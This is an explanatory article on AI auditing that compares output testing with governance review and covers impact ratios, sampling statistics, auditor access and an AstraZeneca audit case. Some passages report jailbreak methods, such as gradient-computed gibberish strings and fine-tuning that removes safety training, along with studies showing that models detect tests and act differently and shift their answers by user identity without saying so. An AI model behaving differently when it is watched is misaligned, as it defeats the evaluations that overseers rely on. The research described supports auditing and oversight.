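# AI audits that combine tests of system outputs with reviews of governance

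## What an AI audit is and why two kinds developed

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated baseline such as a law, a standard, a policy or a public claim by the company. It is carried out by people who are operationally independent, which means they do not build or run what they examine and are not responsible for it. Regulators use audits to check whether a system is legal, developers use them to catch problems early, and outsiders use them to decide how far to trust a product.

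The term "AI auditing" is used for two different kinds of work. In output testing, auditors give a system chosen inputs, or sample its real use, and measure what it produces. In governance review, they examine the policies, roles, records and decisions by which an organisation builds, releases and monitors a system. The split between the two is older than AI. Jakob Mökander argued in *Auditing of AI* (2023), a review of the field, that auditors should join them. A combined audit bases its conclusions on both, and whether it is worth the effort depends on what each kind of evidence can show.

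### Subject, baseline, evidence, conclusion

Suppose an inspector checks a restaurant kitchen against a rule that chilled food must stay at or below 5 °C. The kitchen is the subject of the audit and the rule is the baseline. The inspector puts a thermometer in the fridge and reads 9 °C, then opens the temperature log, where someone has written "4" every morning for a month. The reading and the log are evidence. The inspector compares them with the rule and reaches two findings, that the fridge is too warm and that the log is unreliable. The inspector then uses the findings to draw a conclusion about the subject, perhaps that this kitchen does not keep its food safe.

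Output testing works like the thermometer, which shows how warm the fridge is today. A governance review is more like reading the log and asking the staff a few questions to find out whether anyone would notice and act if the fridge warmed up next week. Auditors would call the daily temperature check a control, meaning a rule or mechanism meant to prevent or catch a problem. The row of identical fours in the log suggests that nobody was really carrying it out.

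These terms are common to auditing in general. In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization, an audit is a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the "audit criteria", ISO's name for the baseline. Auditors have limited time and money, so they normally work from samples, and the choice of sample affects how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusion. The confidence that an audit justifies is its assurance. (ISO also uses the phrase "combined audit", but for an audit of two or more management systems at one organisation.)

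The subject of an AI audit is easy to get wrong. It can be a person, an organisation, a piece of technology or some mixture of these. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 publications on audits that extend beyond the model to its connections with other software, users and the place of use. One publication set out to audit systems for classifying melanoma but measured only properties of the model, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches), which does not show what a clinic does with the classifier's answer.

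Audits also differ in the baseline they use. Mökander sorts them into technical, legal and ethics-based audits, according to whether the auditor compares the subject with a performance specification, a statute or a set of voluntary principles. In 2021, for instance, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to compare its use of AI with its own published ethics principles. In practice the types overlap, because an auditor usually needs technical measurements to show that a system breaks discrimination law.

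*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for scrutinising the companies that build the most capable systems, distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, while evaluation means measuring or characterising a system or the organisation that operates it. An audit may involve either or both, but it also has a qualified examiner, a systematic procedure and a conclusion others can rely on. A benchmark score that a developer publishes about its own model is an evaluation, but it becomes evidence in an audit only when someone independent checks it and compares it with a baseline.

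### Three older traditions

Mökander traces AI auditing to financial audits, safety audits and a type of social science experiment. The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts given aloud. Modern financial auditing began in Britain with the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders in large industrial companies had entrusted their money to professional managers and wanted to hold them to account. Auditors at first checked past transactions. From the 1980s they also assessed companies' internal processes and controls to find risks before losses occurred.

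Safety auditing grew out of the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where workers formed unions and demanded better conditions. A safety auditor checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law. Auditors' tools include checklists and interviews, and they focus much of their attention on workplace culture, since most accidents in engineered systems start with flawed requirements or handling mistakes rather than a broken part. They need the business's cooperation and often struggle to get the evidence they want.

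To social scientists, an audit is a field experiment in which they vary a trait at random and observe how people or institutions respond. They have run such experiments since the 1950s. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar in content but had either white-sounding or black-sounding names. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. The researchers needed only an advertised job from the employers.

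Output testing descends from audits of employers and keeps nearly the same design, with software in the employer's place. The auditor submits inputs that differ in one respect and compares the outputs, without seeing any code. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru took a similar approach in 2018, when they showed that systems for classifying faces by gender were significantly more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. Auditors of hiring software make a similar comparison when they calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

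Governance review comes from accounting and safety inspection, partly through conventional IT audits. Auditors use records, interviews and controls as evidence, and need the organization to give them access. A current example is certification of a company's "AI management system", the policies and processes it uses to direct its work on AI. Under a standard published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025), third parties carry out this certification and must show that they are competent to do so.

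The two kinds of audit differ in motive as well as method. Social scientists who run audit studies have often wanted to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. The accounting scholar Michael Power, who called audit a "ritual of verification", argues that professional auditors mainly provide reassurance.

### Mökander's distinction and his proposal

Mökander calls audits of the first line narrow, or technology-oriented, and audits of the other broad, or process-oriented. Narrow audits are good at gathering evidence of unlawful discrimination, and researchers can carry them out without the developer's permission. But auditors cannot tell from a skewed output alone what caused it. A broad audit can trace the problem to unrepresentative training data or inadequate testing before release, if the developer gives auditors access to its files.

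Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, adopt the same distinction and describe the broad kind as both effective and complete because it detects harmful behaviour and uncovers its causes. That holds only if the broad audit includes some testing of outputs, since an auditor who reads only policies and minutes may never learn that the system misbehaves. Mökander thinks narrow tests should be part of the broader procedure.

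He writes that both literatures are flourishing but "seldom have dialogue with each other". This is his judgement from reading the field, and he does not count how often one camp cites the other. Auditing practice offers some support for the idea that the two need each other. In 2022, Hasan and colleagues looked back on four years of auditing for clients in several industries and described broad ethical risk assessments and narrow bias tests as dependent on one another.

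What Mökander wants is a set of "structured and holistic procedures" covering how people design and use AI systems and also how those systems affect users, societies and the natural environment over time. He concludes that a feasible and effective audit meets five conditions:

1. The procedure is structured and transparent.
2. The scope is clearly defined, and so is the baseline.
3. The audit includes both technology-oriented and process-oriented assessment.
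4. Monitoring of the system is continuous.
5. The auditors are independent third parties.

The list omits effects on society and the environment, which the proposal includes, so an auditor could satisfy every condition without measuring either. The list is stricter on independence than Mökander's definition of an audit, which allows a company's internal audit team to do the work if it is operationally independent of what it reviews. He conceded that empirical research had not yet substantiated claims about what AI audits achieve or about their limits. In 2023, the case for joining the two kinds of audit therefore rested mostly on argument and on analogy with other industries.

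### Who audits, and when

Auditors classify audits by the examiner's relationship to the organisation being examined. In a first-party audit, ISO explains, an organisation examines itself, using its own staff or people acting on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or other interested party examines the organisation, as when a hospital checks the supplier of its diagnostic software. A third-party audit is conducted by a body independent of the developer, the deployer and their customers, such as a certification firm or a regulator. ISO asks internal auditors to be independent of the function they audit where practicable, and accepts that this may not be practicable in a small organisation.

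Internal auditors have the easiest access to code, data and colleagues. However, Verma and colleagues point out that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely share the results. External auditors are more credible, but if they audit a system after its release, harm from a fault may spread before anyone fixes it.

ISO's third category is broad enough to include certification firms paid by the companies they certify. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, divides auditors more finely. Its scale rises from self-review to a second team in the same organisation and reporting line, then a separate organisation that the auditee engages and pays, and finally a regulator or comparable third party. This score for the auditor, P, is one of three. The others are S, for the independence of the technical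 substrate (the model and version, the rules loaded, the host), and E, for the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, min(P, S, E), so even an audit by a regulator gets a low grade if its evidence is poor.

Few of the publications that Davis and colleagues reviewed involve outside auditors. Over half specify no explicit auditor role, nearly three-quarters take an internal approach, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. They compare this with aerospace, where external auditors follow a recognised standard and use system-level tests to look for system-level faults, and conclude that most of the AI work is closer to evaluation than to formal audit. The comparison is fair, but the figures better reflect the methods researchers have designed than the audits paying clients receive, because about two-thirds of the publications propose a method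 without applying an existing one and the search relied mainly on academic databases.

The timing of an audit limits what the auditor can examine. *Advancing accountability in AI*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), divides the life of a system into planning and design, data collection and processing, model building and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* adds retirement. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency uses a simpler scheme of discovery, operation and retirement in its *AI system lifecycle*. The agency warns that development is iterative and that a team may have to return to the design or the data if problems are found after release.

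A governance review can begin at the planning stage, but output testing needs a working model. Auditors call an examination before release *ex ante* and one after release *ex post*. Ex post examinations matter because new data and new users can change how a system performs. Policymakers seem to think about risk mostly at the late stages. MIT's *AI lifecycle stages* used a language model to classify a large collection of AI governance documents and found that they mention risks most often in connection with deployment and operation rather than data collection. An auditor who uses such documents as a baseline may have little guidance for judging a developer's early choices.

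### Five positions

Defenders of output testing argue that auditors should judge a system by what it does, which they can measure without trusting the developer. Defenders of governance review reply that a test covers one version of a system under the test's conditions, while the organisation keeps making decisions about every later version. Mökander argues that auditors need both for any given system. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) develops this position into separate audits of governance, model and application that inform one another. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security, its safety decisions and the AI systems it uses only in-house. Sceptics doubt that audits as now practised correct much, and some fear that a favourable report helps bring a harmful system into use.

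## The case for auditing what systems do

Defenders of output testing argue that policies and sign-offs protect people only by changing how a system behaves, so auditors should measure that behaviour when they can. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system loses the job even if the company behind the system has an excellent fairness policy.

The history of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games, gives some support to auditing what systems do. The company tried to remove bias from every model it built. Researchers whose study it funded inspected seven of the models and agreed that it had trained them under a constraint against adverse impact. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later examined the recommendations of the company's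 models in 4.2 million real applications. By the usual US standard, about one position in ten showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

Tests of software are also easy to repeat. An employer would soon notice one résumé arriving under a thousand names, but an auditor can send a model the same text a thousand times, and a second auditor can rerun the test to check the first. Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, a test nobody could run on human recruiters, and found that each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one. In reality, 4% of the people who applied to ten positions received none.

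Outsiders can often test a system without permission, since anyone can question a public chatbot. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of the evidence auditors need, argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system under audit, because this yields concrete evidence about that specific system. Auditors don't need to know how a system works inside to test it, so they can use the same test on rival companies' products.

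This freedom has limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an outsider who has to wait for the public release must test the model through its safety filters, which can hide what the underlying model can do. Caps on the number of queries may leave too few results for a firm conclusion. Any harm may also have begun by the time outsiders can test the model.

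### From a claim to a result

An output test begins with a claim that evidence could refute, such as "For this job, our hiring tool selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men." This claim is testable because it specifies a measure, a threshold and a population, whereas "Our hiring tool is fair" is too vague to test.

An audit's verdict can depend on which measure the auditor chooses. The impact ratio compares selection rates among all applicants. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) also uses the equal opportunity difference, which compares selection rates only among qualified applicants. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 1,000 men and 60 of 400 women, and everyone selected is qualified. The impact ratio is 15% divided by 20%, or 0.75. But if only 300 of the men and 90 of the women who applied were qualified, the employer selected two-thirds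 of the qualified applicants in each group, and the equal opportunity difference is zero. An auditor should therefore commit to a measure before seeing the results.

Next the auditor chooses inputs. In a matched test, modelled on the résumé experiments, only one trait varies, so any difference in the outputs comes from that trait or from chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026) applies this design to AI agents, giving them invented profiles under names that suggest different races and sexes. The impact ratio fell below 0.80 in one of the 34 comparisons. That comparison was a hiring task in which Anthropic's Sonnet model selected 50.0% of candidates with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names, a ratio of 0.774. The paper treats this as a screening result because researchers picked the 24 profiles for a purpose, so they don't represent a population.

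In adversarial testing, the tester instead looks for inputs that make the system fail, for instance by rewording a forbidden request until a chatbot complies. One success proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't indicate how often ordinary users will encounter it, because they aren't trying to cause it.

Auditors then have to split the results by group at the right level. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the company's own researchers had earlier reported aggregate figures that gave no reason for scrutiny. But US guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues separately examined the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% showed adverse impact. Some of these results could be due to chance because there were hundreds of comparisons, and correcting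 for this reduced the figure to 10.6%. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the true figures could be somewhat different.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The threshold of 0.80 comes from the US four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may also be evidence of adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not be if it is based on small numbers.

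To allow for luck, Bommasani and colleagues require both a ratio below 0.8 and a *z* score of at least 1.96. The *z* score is the gap between two selection rates divided by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

In the formula, s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups had the same chance of selection, *z* would fall outside ±1.96 about one time in twenty. The table applies the formula to the employer above and to one with a tenth as many applicants. Its last column gives an approximate 95% range for the true ratio.

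| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 60 of 400 | 0.75 | 2.2 | 0.58 to 0.98 |
| 20 of 100 | 6 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.33 to 1.73 |

Both employers fail the four-fifths test, but the gap between men's and women's selection rates is statistically significant only at the larger one. At the smaller employer, two more women among the successful candidates would have made the rates equal. Yet its figures are also compatible with a system that selects women at a third of the rate for men, so they do not clear it. An audit report that gives only the ratio, 0.75, leaves out this difference between the two employers.

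The ratio also does not determine whether a practice is legal. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticizes researchers who equate the two. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects, but an employer can defend a low ratio by showing that the procedure is job-related and necessary to the business.

The rule may not last, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain it. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The Justice Department has called the guidelines on disparate-impact liability unconstitutional, but the law firm DLA Piper, in *US federal*, advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact. Auditors will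 still have uses for the rule's arithmetic, since New York City's hiring-audit law also relies on comparing success rates.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

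Even this bound holds only if the 3,000 requests are a random sample of real users' requests. More generally, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave. The paper concludes that auditors should be able to look inside the system.

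### What more access adds

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. In the table below, weights are the numbers a model learns in training, activations are the values it computes while processing an input, and gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the result.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run test sets, matched tests and manual attacks |
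| Gray-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Guide attacks with those probabilities and measure with less noise |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to train the model further | Compute attacks, study internal representations, bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results | Trace faults to their sources and aim tests at gaps in the developer's own |

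White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor can use gradients to calculate which change to an input pushes the model towards a bad output. This can find strings of apparent gibberish that break the model's safeguards and that no human tester would think to try. An auditor can also train the model further on a small number of harmful examples, which can remove the effects of its safety training almost entirely and reveal what that training had suppressed.

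Internal evidence can also suggest that a system does not have a particular failure. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. To show that it does not, a black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which it did not do so. If a white-box auditor found that nothing in the model's activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that would be much better evidence, although Casper and colleagues concede that the tools for reading activations are imperfect.

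Black-box testers can do more than this may suggest. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who computed them on an openly available model and then tried them on the closed models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and leaves open which settings call for deeper access. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access where more scrutiny is needed and ask auditors always to disclose the access they had.

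Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that third-party access to the most capable systems is often limited to black-box queries and remains at the developer's discretion. The same month, Charnock and colleagues reported some improvement, including access to models' written reasoning, but found that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

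The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates to a model, gray-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for the largest jumps or when a decision to release depends on the result. Each step up increases the risk of exposing the developer's confidential information. Even gray-box access may let an evaluator work out a model's size from its output probabilities. Controlled interfaces that let auditors run analyses without copying the model reduce this risk.

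### When tests do not resemble use

Black-box results are faithful to how a system behaves on the auditor's inputs, but real users may supply very different ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore goes too far in describing these results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked 17 text models, in realistic scenarios, whether they were human. Depending on the model, 8% to 92% of replies to direct questions disclosed that the speaker was an AI. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. AISI also found that only 31% of people ask directly when the situation is ambiguous, and that people's questions are far more diverse than machine-written ones. A test built on a few stock questions could therefore rank the models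 wrongly. AISI addressed this problem by collecting questions from people, at some expense. A single instruction to conceal the truth pushed disclosure below 30% in even the best models, so an auditor needs to test the product with its actual instructions.

Realistic questions are not enough if a model can tell it is being tested. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme gave leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which were tests. The models did nearly as well as humans but tended to overestimate the likelihood of a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests during its own safety evaluation.

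A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it in its output. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that turns a model's activations into readable text. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that the tool found signs of suspicion in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real sessions. The tool's training does not guarantee accurate descriptions, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

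### Who the model thinks is asking

Researchers led by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models also respond to the identity of the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, worked mainly with Claude Code, a coding tool that shows the model the user's email address. They added a short note with the user's name and background, and made up four groups of 70 identities:

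- prominent people in AI
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans, as the baseline

Claude then received the same items, about 100 per task, from each identity. In one task, the model chose an action in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. In the others, it estimated its chance of solving a hard exam question, graded an answer, or responded to a borderline harmful request. The asker's identity was irrelevant to all of the tasks.

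The average effects were small but very unlikely to be due to chance. When answering prominent AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident in its chosen action than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident about the exam question. Grades were lower by 0.11 points out of 10. Claude also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points in the dilemmas and 10 points on borderline requests. On average, it refused this group about as often as ordinary users.

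Some names produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread among ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. The researchers stress that these results describe how a model reacts to a name and are not evidence about the person. In a check on 24 models from six families, Askell's identity lowered confidence in 22, and in 16 the drop was statistically significant.

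Auditors who read a model's written reasoning would mostly have missed this. In the main experiment, an automated judge found a mention of the user's identity in 0.84% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, mentioned it in 30% of its reasoning traces, and the latest Claude and GPT models in under 3%.

The headline averages probably overstate the effect for a typical task and user. The team scaled up tasks and Claude models that had shown an effect in a pilot, and hand-picked the AI figures, favouring safety researchers. Several tasks with more objective answers showed no effect in the pilot. Most of the measures are also the model's statements about itself, not its performance on critical work. Still, many safety evaluations use made-up names and companies, and this study gives good reason to think these tests can miss behaviour that depends on a real name. The study also supports output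 testing, because the team found the effect with a matched test and no access to the models' internals. Other auditors can vary the user's identity in the same way.

### Sampling real interactions

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, goes further. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must sample a model's behavior when it has not detected that they are observing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study of user identity, is not convinced by random sampling of real interactions because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

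The pymetrics research supports both of them. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in real decisions that inspecting seven models had given no reason to expect, which is Chiodo's point. But the decisions dated from 2018 to 2022 and the findings appeared in 2026, long after the applicants had gone elsewhere. Faster sampling would shorten the delay, but it could reveal a failure only after a user had triggered it, which is too late if the failure is rare and catastrophic. Sampling also loses one of the main advantages of output testing, because outsiders usually cannot see other people's interactions unless the company shares its records. It makes sense to use designed tests for dangers that have not yet occurred and samples of real use to estimate how often known problems occur.

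### Fair results by unlawful means

Even perfectly representative results can mislead. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a hypothetical employer whose algorithm favours one group and who adjusts the scores by group until the totals look balanced. An audit of outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids such adjustments.

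A matched test could catch this employer. The auditor would submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's recorded group, and check whether the scores differ. To do this, the auditor would need to query the whole system, including the step that adjusts the scores. An auditor who receives only a table of selection rates has to ask how the company produced them.

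## The case for auditing how organisations work

An auditor who asks how an employer arrived at its selection rates has moved from output testing to governance review. Defenders of governance review point out that a system is shaped by the people who choose its training data, decide which test results are good enough and approve its release. An auditor who examines those decisions can learn why a system fails and whether the organisation's next system is likely to fail too.

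Suppose a company sells hiring software, and a test finds that its model selects women at 0.75 times the rate for men. A reviewer with access to the company's files might find that a tester had reported the gap and a product manager released the model anyway. Retraining might fix this model, but a company that overrules its testers will probably release another faulty one.

Governance review covers future systems too, since a rule about who may approve a release applies to every later version. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, call such reviews forward-looking for this reason. They also cite an estimate that fixing a software bug found during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it at the design stage. Reviewing processes also requires less access to proprietary code and data than inspecting the code does.

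Perhaps most important, a governance review can show whether a company would notice a fault and fix it. No developer prevents every failure, so it matters a lot whether complaints reach someone with the authority to withdraw the system. Testing a chatbot's outputs, even with a million requests, would not show whether anyone reads the complaints.

### How a governance review works

The reviewer first sets the scope by choosing the systems, parts of the company, period and baseline. This requires a full list of the company's AI systems, because otherwise the riskiest one might be left out. Suppose the hiring company has a policy that no new version of a model may go live until it has passed a bias test and the head of risk has signed off. The reviewer decides to examine this control over the past year.

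Reading the policy shows whether the control would work if everyone followed it. The control's design would be flawed if, for example, the policy did not define a passing result, let the sales director waive the test, or did not count a change to the model's instructions as a new version.

Next, the reviewer traces one release from start to finish. For a version that went live on 3 June, the reviewer would collect the original request, a description of the training data, the bias test results, the sign-off and the server log, and check that they agree. A sign-off dated 5 June would mean the head of risk approved the version after its release. The reviewer also learns which records the process produces.

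Interviews help explain the records. It helps to interview the engineers and the head of risk separately, and to ask about events instead of rules, for example when a version last failed the bias test and what happened next. If nobody can remember a failure in three years, the test may be too easy. One auditor told Mökander and Floridi that the "really rich information" came from follow-up questions rather than a prepared list.

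None of this establishes that staff followed the control all year, so the reviewer samples records to test its operating effectiveness.

### What 59 records can show

Suppose the company released 1,000 updates across its products last year. The reviewer draws 59 of them at random and finds a timely sign-off for every one. If the company had skipped the sign-off for 5% of its releases, the chance of such a clean sample would have been about

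0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

or just under 5%. If it had skipped more, the chance would have been smaller still. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the company missed fewer than 5% of its sign-offs. A sample of 58 would fall just short, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051. The reasoning is the same as for a clean output test, with releases in place of requests.

If the sample contains one missed sign-off, the reviewer needs 93 records to support the same conclusion. Even when a sample of 59 contains no missed sign-offs, there may be quite a few among the other records. A 5% failure rate would mean 50 missed sign-offs in 1,000 releases, and a company that skipped 2% of its sign-offs would have about a 30% chance of producing a clean sample.

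The calculation also holds only if the reviewer draws records at random from a complete list. If the company picks the records, the 95% figure does not apply. When there are only a few releases a year, as with a developer's largest models, the reviewer can check them all.

A signature is also weak evidence that the signer read a document carefully. If the head of risk approved a 40-page test report one minute after receiving it, the control failed even though the report was signed. Reviewers can look for such cases by comparing timestamps or repeating some of the tests.

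Reviewers then grade the failures they find. Missing one sign-off on a small update while the head of risk was ill is less serious than missing the sign-off on every release before a sales deadline. Certification auditors call a failure major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and minor otherwise. Several minor failures with a common cause may amount to a major one. The company must then remove the cause, not just add the missing signatures.

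### Two ISO standards and a SOC 2 report

Companies can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that sets out what an AI management system must contain (ISO, 2023). Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must have a risk assessment process that gives consistent results when repeated, and it must consider how its systems could affect individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. It also compares its controls with a reference list and writes a "statement of applicability" justifying each one it includes or leaves out. Other clauses cover monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and the correction of failures.

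However, the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two hiring companies could both earn certificates even though one tolerates a much larger gap between men and women. ISO also notes in its definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

A companion standard from ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the firms that issue these certificates. Among its requirements are the following:

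- Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI.
- The certifier may not advise its client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out the client's internal audits under any name.
- The client must disclose in advance any relevant records, code or data that it will not show. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without them, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants suitable access.
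- The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system.

The tracing requirement matters most to the argument that governance reviews find causes. One year of AI experience seems like little preparation for tracing, although team members can pool their expertise.

The certifier must also state on the certificate that the document does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company cannot use it to present a chatbot as certified, though a firm that certifies products may take it into account.

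Many software companies show their customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting*, by the audit firm A-LIGN, describes two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, so a customer who wants to know whether staff followed the rules needs this type.

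A SOC 2 report can support a hiring company's claim that it protects applicants' data, but the company could protect the data perfectly and still reject women unfairly. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more relevant because it indicates that the company has a process for considering such harms. A customer cannot learn from either document how often the model fails or what its impact ratio is.

### The AstraZeneca audit

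The fullest public account of a governance review of AI covers AstraZeneca, a drug company that had an outsider audit its AI practices in 2021. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. They disclose as a limitation that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

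The company had about 76,000 employees and used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published principles for ethical data and AI, under which its systems should be:

- private and secure
- explainable and transparent
- fair
- accountable
- human-centric and socially beneficial

To put the principles into practice, AstraZeneca wrote an online playbook for developers and a compliance document that broke the principles down into more concrete commitments. It also set up a board to review high-risk uses and an internal advisory service. The audit was the last of these measures, with the principles as its baseline.

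A professional services firm, which the researchers do not name, did the audit in the last quarter of 2021. One part covered governance structures and processes across the company, and the other looked in depth at selected projects that built or used AI. In both, the auditors interviewed decision-makers and read samples of documentation. Some staff were surprised that the auditors did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs, and one participant said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

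AstraZeneca struggled early on to decide what counted as AI for the audit. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would leave risks unexamined, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects", one manager insisted, describing the work as large-scale analytics. The company eventually set the scope using examples instead of a definition. It excluded a routine statistical test in data analysis but included an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial.

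This was a sensible way to help staff decide whether the principles applied to them, but it did not produce a list of the company's AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. The findings may be accurate for those projects, but they cannot support statistical conclusions about the rest.

Standards were uneven too. AstraZeneca let each business area develop its own AI governance as long as it was consistent with the principles. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, tended to think of risks to patients, while sales and marketing staff thought of financial or contractual ones. "High-risk" ratings from different areas might therefore not be comparable. Mökander and Floridi suggest using the same procedure everywhere to check compliance with rules, but adapting more open-ended questions about risk to each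 area.

Systems from outside suppliers were also difficult to audit. The compliance document called for robust, inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how the company had collected and cleaned its training data. For one system, a participant in an audit meeting replied, "We don't have access to that data." The researchers warn that if a company applies stricter rules to its own systems than to purchased ones, it may end up outsourcing its riskiest projects. They recommend adding ethical criteria to existing procurement checks.

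The audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person, even though it was fairly light and included no technical tests. About four full-time staff had also worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. Some of the benefit came before the audit began, because the prospect of it led managers to discuss the principles with their teams. But parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document at the time of the audit.

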